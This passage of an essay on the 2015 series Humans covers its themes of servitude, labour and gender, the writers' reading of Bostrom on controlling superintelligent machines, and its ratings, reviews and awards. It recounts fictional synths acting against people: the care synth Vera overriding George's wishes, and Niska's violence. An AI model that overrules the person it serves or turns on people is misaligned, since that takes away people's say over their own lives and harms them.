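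This is a good reason to be wary of Niska, but not to fear every free synth. Max has no Asimov blocks either, and he fights only to protect Leo. In Gizmodo's *In AMC's New Android Show Humans, People Are the Real Monsters*, Vincent, Brackley and two of their actors said that the humans were the show's monsters.

Vera would pass any safety test that Niska failed. Her job is to keep George healthy, and she puts his health ahead of his wishes. George resents her all the more because synths like her still use parts of his early designs. In the third episode he locks her in a room so he can take Odi for a drive, then crashes the car. Vera had a point about what was good for him. But George is an adult in his own home, living with a machine that obeys the health service instead of him. Making synths obedient does not help people in his position, because someone else gives the orders.

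### Work, housework and the mechanical maid

Synths also threaten people's jobs, which is why Mattie has stopped trying at school. In the second episode she is caught after tampering with a synth that belongs to the school. We Are People holds rallies for those who feel the same way about synths, and Pete joins one after his wife throws him out. A man looking at one of the movement's posters tells Niska, whose contact lenses hide that she is a synth, that humans need to be reminded that they are the dominant species.

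Portside's *This New TV Show About The Robot Uprising Reminds Us How Complicated* compares these rallies to campaigns against immigrants, and recycling synths to deporting people. The comparison works well for Mia and Niska but is less fair to the people at the rallies, who have never heard of conscious synths. A worker who loses a job to an ordinary synth has much the same complaint as one replaced by a conveyor belt.

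In Channel 4's interview, Brackley looked beyond wages and asked whether work is part of what makes us who we are, and what happens to people who hand over their professions, their cooking and the care of their children to machines. "Are we becoming less, and they're becoming more?" he said. Joe's family faces this problem as soon as Anita makes breakfast. Sophie asks if there is a party, and Joe tells her that this is what breakfast is supposed to be like, which is unkind to Laura.

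Martell points out that nobody in the house seems to consider sharing the chores. Portside similarly complains that Joe buys a synth when he could have done more of the work himself. It adds that the careers of many professional women already depend on badly paid domestic workers, many of them immigrants. Anita fits easily into this arrangement, and because she is a synth, Joe does not have to pay her.

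Wächter's article gives the fullest account of why the machine doing this work looks like a woman. Its title comes from the opening credits, where an advertising voice promises that a mechanical maid can do more than serve breakfast in bed. Wächter argues that the series evokes a sexist fantasy to expose it. Anita is always smiling, always available and better at housework than Laura, much like the Victorian ideal of the "angel in the house". Wächter adds that casting Gemma Chan, whose parents were Chinese immigrants, brings in the stereotype of the submissive Asian woman.

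The Swedish original puts less blame on the mother. There, the parents share the housework, and their Anita comes free with a care robot for the grandfather.

Wächter's main claim is that treating women as objects and making objects look like women reinforce each other. She thinks *Humans* rejects the argument that sex robots would protect women by giving violent or exploitative men a substitute. She cites Niska's words to the brothel keeper and the party scene, where the boys use a synth to practise ignoring what a woman wants. The scenes make this fear vivid, but they aren't evidence that real men would behave this way.

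She also describes a change in how the women treat one another. The early episodes set Laura and Anita up as rivals for the role of mother. From the third episode, after Anita saves Toby, Laura and Mattie both try to find out who she is, and the rivalry gradually becomes an alliance.

Wächter criticises the series for never questioning the division into male and female. A factory has to give a synth some kind of body, and this world's manufacturers, unsurprisingly, make sexy maids. But synths that become conscious go on behaving as men or women according to the bodies they were given, which Wächter finds odd, since a newly conscious machine might have no reason to be either. Much of her evidence comes from the third series, in which large numbers of synths have become conscious, but the first series gives her some support. Elster made one conscious synth to be a mother and another to replace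 his wife, and neither ever wonders whether she has to be a woman.

Her account of servant machines covers the male ones in less detail. Simon is as attractive as Anita, and in the sixth episode his relationship with Jill becomes sexual. Pete's jealousy of him mirrors Laura's unease about Anita. The series spends much less time on whether Simon could have refused.

### The writers on the risks of AI

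Vincent and Brackley told Den of Geek that their most useful source was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that far surpass human intelligence and how people might keep them under control. They said they did not understand all of it, but got lots of ideas from a chapter on what goals such a machine might have.

Sam Vincent, who co-wrote the series, told Channel 4 he would call himself "an optimist" about AI. He did not expect it to wipe anything out soon, and he said that alarmists get most of the media attention. He also could not imagine anyone halting the research. He found it harder to say how living with such machines would change people, which the series set out to explore.

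This helps explain why *Humans* uses so little of Bostrom's central problem, that people may be unable to control a machine much cleverer than they are. Elster's synths are strong and quick but not clever enough to take over the world, and Hobb is able to control Fred by changing his code. The series can therefore focus on whether Hobb has any right to control him.

In the master's thesis *Exploring Posthuman Conundrums and Policy Recommendations for Fostering Peaceful Co-Existence* (Harvard Extension School, 2018), Anderson Ravindran argues that trying to control intelligent machines leads people to mistreat them. The thesis reports a strong correlation between control and mistreatment in *Westworld* and *Humans*, but fiction cannot establish such a correlation, because the writers of both shows decided how much of each to include. The thesis also takes its main example from the second series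 of *Humans*, in which a newly conscious synth called Hester learns from the people hunting her that violence works.

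## Audiences, critics and later scholarship

Channel 4 announced *Humans* in April 2014 as a joint production with Xbox Entertainment Studios, Microsoft's television studio. According to VODzilla.co's *Channel 4 TV review*, *Humans* would have been Microsoft's rival to Sony's series *Powers*. Microsoft then closed the studio, and AMC replaced it as the American partner. Filming began that autumn on a budget of £12 million, or £1.5 million an episode.

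AMC wanted few changes. Vincent and Brackley told Den of Geek that the network gave good notes and never tried to make the show less British. They did drop the phrase "milk float" because people kept asking what it meant.

Junkee's *ABC2's 'Humans' Turns Our Reliance On Technology Into Civil Rights Sci-Fi* describes the actors' "synth school" as a day-long workshop, though Chan spoke of weeks. Brackley did not want the synths to tilt their heads quizzically, and compared their movement to a Japanese tea ritual. The make-up designer, Vickie Lang, left the synths' skin shiny where she would normally have powdered it. The costume designer, Ian Fulcher, dressed the humans in autumn colours and the synths in fresh, springlike clothes without pockets or warm layers, except for Odi, who wears a Christmas jumper that George's wife knitted.

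For a week in May 2015, passers-by on Regent Street in London could design their own synth on interactive screens at a fake shop called Persona Synthetics. Actors posing as synths walked around central London. Channel 4 ran a trailer that looked like an advertisement for a household robot called Sally, and eBay carried a "buy it now" listing for a synth. Awards Daily's *Series Review* called the campaign extraordinary, but The Independent's *Humans, Channel 4* said viewers could already have guessed the plot from it.

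### The audience

The viewing figures for the first series vary a great deal with what they count:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First episode, on the night | 3.4 million | 1.73 million |
| First episode, main channel, with catch-up | 5.47 million | |
| First episode, fullest count | 6.81 million | 2.5 million |
| Average episode | 4.12 million (main channel, with catch-up) | 1.18 million (on the night) |

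The Media Leader's *Creepy C4 drama Humans wraps up and secures a 2nd series* put the British opener's audience on the night at 3.4 million. Some accounts give 5.47 million as the live audience, almost certainly wrongly. Another 655,000 people watched on Channel 4 +1, which repeats the channel's programmes an hour later. Adding them to the 5.47 million gives 6.1 million, which Channel 4's *Humans charges up for a second series* describes as a consolidated figure, meaning that it includes catch-up viewing. The 6.81 million presumably allows more time for catch-up. The American figure of 2.5 million, from AMC (2015), includes three days of catch-up.

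The Media Leader said that the audience fell steadily, to 2.2 million for the finale, as the story became harder for casual viewers to follow. With catch-up viewing included, however, the main channel's audience dropped from 5.47 million to 3.63 million by the third episode and then held steady. The finale's 4.00 million was the highest since the second episode. Casual viewers therefore seem to have left early, before the plot became complicated, and many of those who stayed were watching later.

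Channel 4 called *Humans* its highest-rated originated drama in 20 years, based on the first episode's 6.1 million viewers. "Originated" excludes series bought from abroad. Other accounts say it was the channel's biggest drama since *The Camomile Lawn* in 1992. *Humans* also held the channel's record for the average audience of a drama series, at 4.7 million including catch-up viewing, until *Kiri* reached 4.9 million in 2018. Channel 4's *Kiri consolidates to become C4's most-watched drama ever* dates this record only from "modern records", which presumably begin after *The Camomile Lawn*.

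Ratings were weaker in America than in Britain. Drama Quarterly's *Will C4's robots return?* described them as the only threat to a second series, since AMC might pull out. AMC stayed, and Channel 4 and AMC announced the renewal on 31 July, two days before the British finale.

Vincent and Brackley told Den of Geek they were surprised that a great many viewers sided with the synths against the humans from the start. They concluded that viewers don't necessarily sympathize with characters of their own species. They were answering a question about the response in the two countries and on social media, so the keenest viewers may have shaped their impression. Their impression may still be right. Brandon Nowalk's review of the first episode for The A.V. Club suggests a reason: decades of science fiction, including *Star Trek*, have taught viewers to root for the android or alien whom other characters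 treat as less than human, and to feel pleased with themselves for doing so.

### Reviews from week to week

*Humans* scored 76 out of 100 on Metacritic, from 33 critics. On Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 1* page, 89% of the 62 reviews were favourable, and their average rating was 7.3 out of 10. The average is roughly in line with the Metacritic score, so critics on both sites liked the series but were not wildly enthusiastic.

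Nowalk's opinion varied much more than those totals suggest. He gave the first episode a B and found its world credible, especially because household synths are mostly elaborate computers with a computer's annoyances. But he thought the episode should have ended when Anita looks in on Sophie after Laura has told her not to. He saw the later scene of Anita carrying Sophie down the street as a stunt that makes Anita look faulty rather than conscious.

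Nowalk gave the third episode a C+. He could not believe that nobody in the family brings up Anita's disobedience in saving Toby, or that Mattie hears a synth beg for help and goes upstairs to study the code. He had even less patience with Niska, whom he called a "synth supremacist slasher". By the sixth episode, which he gave an A−, he had warmed to the conscious synths. Niska's anger made emotional sense to him, as it had not in her speeches, once the show revealed that Elster had sexually abused her. He was also surprised to tear up when Leo restores Mia.

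Nowalk gave the finale a C and called it "lazy drama". He complained that Hobb gives in to a feeble threat, the fugitives escape far too easily and most of the ten people on the heroes' side have nothing to do. He was also unconvinced that Karen would abandon her plan after Mia says "Please, sister".

Matt Fowler of IGN also reviewed these four episodes, and his scores varied less: 7.6, 7.8, 8.4 and 7.5 out of 10. He liked the third episode more than Nowalk did, but both critics rated the sixth highest of the four and the finale below the opener.

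The Telegraph gave the finale five stars. The Week's *Humans: time to catch up on the 'slow-burn' sci-fi series* cited the paper as an example of critics slowly coming round, since one of its early reviews had called the show "old hat". But different critics wrote the paper's reviews, so they don't show that anybody at The Telegraph changed their mind. Benji Wilson wrote the "old hat" review, Jasper Rees complained of "conceptual overload", Ed Power gave the third episode three stars, and Michael Hogan reviewed the finale.

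Hogan gave the finale five stars and Nowalk gave it a C, but they agreed more than those ratings suggest. Hogan admired the cast and found the ending "touchingly tender". Nowalk thought the goodbyes were the best part, particularly Mia's to Sophie and Laura. He marked the episode down for its plot, which mattered less to Hogan.

AMC's American broadcast left out the scene in the sixth episode in which Jill's relationship with Simon turns sexual, so Nowalk had to refer readers to the British version to learn what had happened to the couple.

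### What the critics disagreed about

The most common complaint was that the series was unoriginal. Wilson said that *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* had explored its ideas first, and Andrew Billen of The Times found the first episode much less thrilling than *Blade Runner*. We Got This Covered's *Humans Season 1 Review*, based on two episodes, called its themes "tediously overused". Grantland's *Super 'Humans'* agreed that *Black Mirror*, a British anthology series, had handled many of the same ideas more nimbly, but considered the comparison unfair because an eight-part series cannot concentrate on a single mood as a one-off story can.

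Other critics accepted that the plot was old but thought the setting made up for it. The Independent called it "uncomfortably plausible". The Arts Desk's *Humans, Channel 4* also mentioned *Blade Runner*, but gave the series four stars for its satire and its own look and feel. In Broadcast's *A deliciously creepy view of the almost-future*, a round-up of first-night reviews, Christopher Stevens of the Daily Mail said a story does not have to be original if it is told well enough.

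The complaint is fair about the plot in which the authorities hunt conscious robots. It is less fair about the scenes at the Hawkins house, although the domestic setting came from the Swedish series *Real Humans*. Billen said the best thing about the British version was that its viewers had not seen the Swedish one.

Critics who had seen both the Swedish original and the British remake disagreed about which was better. Critics at Large's *To Be or...* (2015) described the original as needlessly churlish and its robots as too much like Barbie and Ken dolls, and said the softer British synths made people's mixed feelings about them believable. Nowalk liked the Swedish robots' shiny make-up and obvious wigs, and thought most of the British changes only made the story more solemn.

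The family scenes divided reviewers too. Den of Geek's *Humans episode 1 review* described "applied mundanity" as the show's greatest strength. The reviewer argued that because the Hawkinses are almost a sitcom family, the episode can introduce them quickly and move on to how each of them reacts to Anita. Hogan called the humdrum suburb a "secret weapon". But Power found a "whiff of cheap soap opera" in George's car crash, and Critics at Large thought the series had too little suspense because of its aim of being on the human side of every issue.

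The show's defenders have the better case on this question. Nowalk often criticised the show harshly, but mostly for its thriller plot, with the hacking, the escapes and Niska with her carving knife. He called Laura's relationship with Mia the centre of the series, and he gave the highest of his four grades to the episode in which Laura talks about her dead brother and Mia answers her.

*The Problem with AMC's Sci-Fi Hit Humans*, published in Religion Dispatches, makes the more serious objection that the series is less concerned with the huge numbers of low-skilled people synths have put out of work than with the feelings of one middle-class family. The essay points out that a synth telephone operator doesn't need a body, and argues that humanlike robots distract viewers from the machines that were already replacing workers in 2015, such as software that sorts legal documents and a robotic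 pharmacy in San Francisco.

Junkee found plenty of politics in the series, noting that the synths do jobs in which people have long suffered dehumanising treatment, including farm labour, care of the elderly and sex work. When Mattie tells her family that Anita is a slave, the scene invites viewers to think about their own part in exploiting people. Junkee also asked whether treating someone as less than human because they are not organic is any more arbitrary than doing so because of their race, sex or class.

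The two readings are compatible, because Junkee writes about the synths and Religion Dispatches mostly about the people they replace. The finale supports Religion Dispatches' reading. It builds up a large We Are People march, which the fugitives use as cover to escape Hobb. The Take complained that the dread leads to nothing, and Fowler said much the same. Nowalk found the march more menacing than anything else in the episode and was almost sorry that it did not turn violent. The essay's point about bodies is a weaker criticism of the series. A series about sorting software would be truer to the labour market, but Toby would not fall in love with the software, and Laura would not fear that it was replacing her as a mother.

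Critics also disagreed about how much the ending leaves open. Hannah Verdier of The Guardian counted "more questions than answers", and Nowalk thought the finale mainly served to keep the story going for another year. Sci-Fi Bulletin replied that many story arcs do finish, and that it was a little disingenuous to call the ending a cliffhanger. Channel 4 had used that word in its announcement, saying that viewers would be left wondering whether the synths could find a way to make others conscious. The synths settle that question in the episode by completing the program. What Niska will do with her copy remains open, and British viewers already knew that a second series was coming.

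### Awards

In 2016 BAFTA, the British film and television academy, nominated *Humans* for best drama series and its audience award, and Daniel Greenway for his editing. The programme's development team won BAFTA's craft award for digital creativity. The design studio Momoco won a Royal Television Society award for the titles, and the four writers won the British Screenwriters' Award for television drama. The Broadcasting Press Guild nominated Chan for best actress. *Humans* topped Digital Spy's vote for the best show of 2015.

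### Science fiction in research

Scholars such as Wächter have read *Humans* closely, but its place in the wider study of AI is harder to measure. The nearest thing to a count is for the Swedish original, *Real Humans*. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traced how academics came to discuss whether artificial beings deserve moral consideration. Harris, a researcher at the Sentience Institute, searched the full text of 270 publications on the subject for the names of well-known works and authors. "Asimov" appeared in 71, "Star Trek" in 23, "Westworld" in 14 and "Real Humans" in seven, or 2.6 percent.

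The British title was not among the search terms, probably because "humans" would have matched nearly everything. Some of the seven publications counted may never mention the programme, since Harris did not check the matches by hand and "real humans" is an ordinary phrase in writing about robots. Harris singles out *Real Humans* and Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* as fiction that deals directly with how people should treat artificial beings, whereas *Star Wars* and *The Terminator* mostly supply familiar examples of robots.

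*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) has the more practical aim of using science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots. Its list of works has more than 700 entries, from H. G. Wells in 1895 to recent non-fiction such as Mark Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics*, so any one television series could make up only a small part of it.
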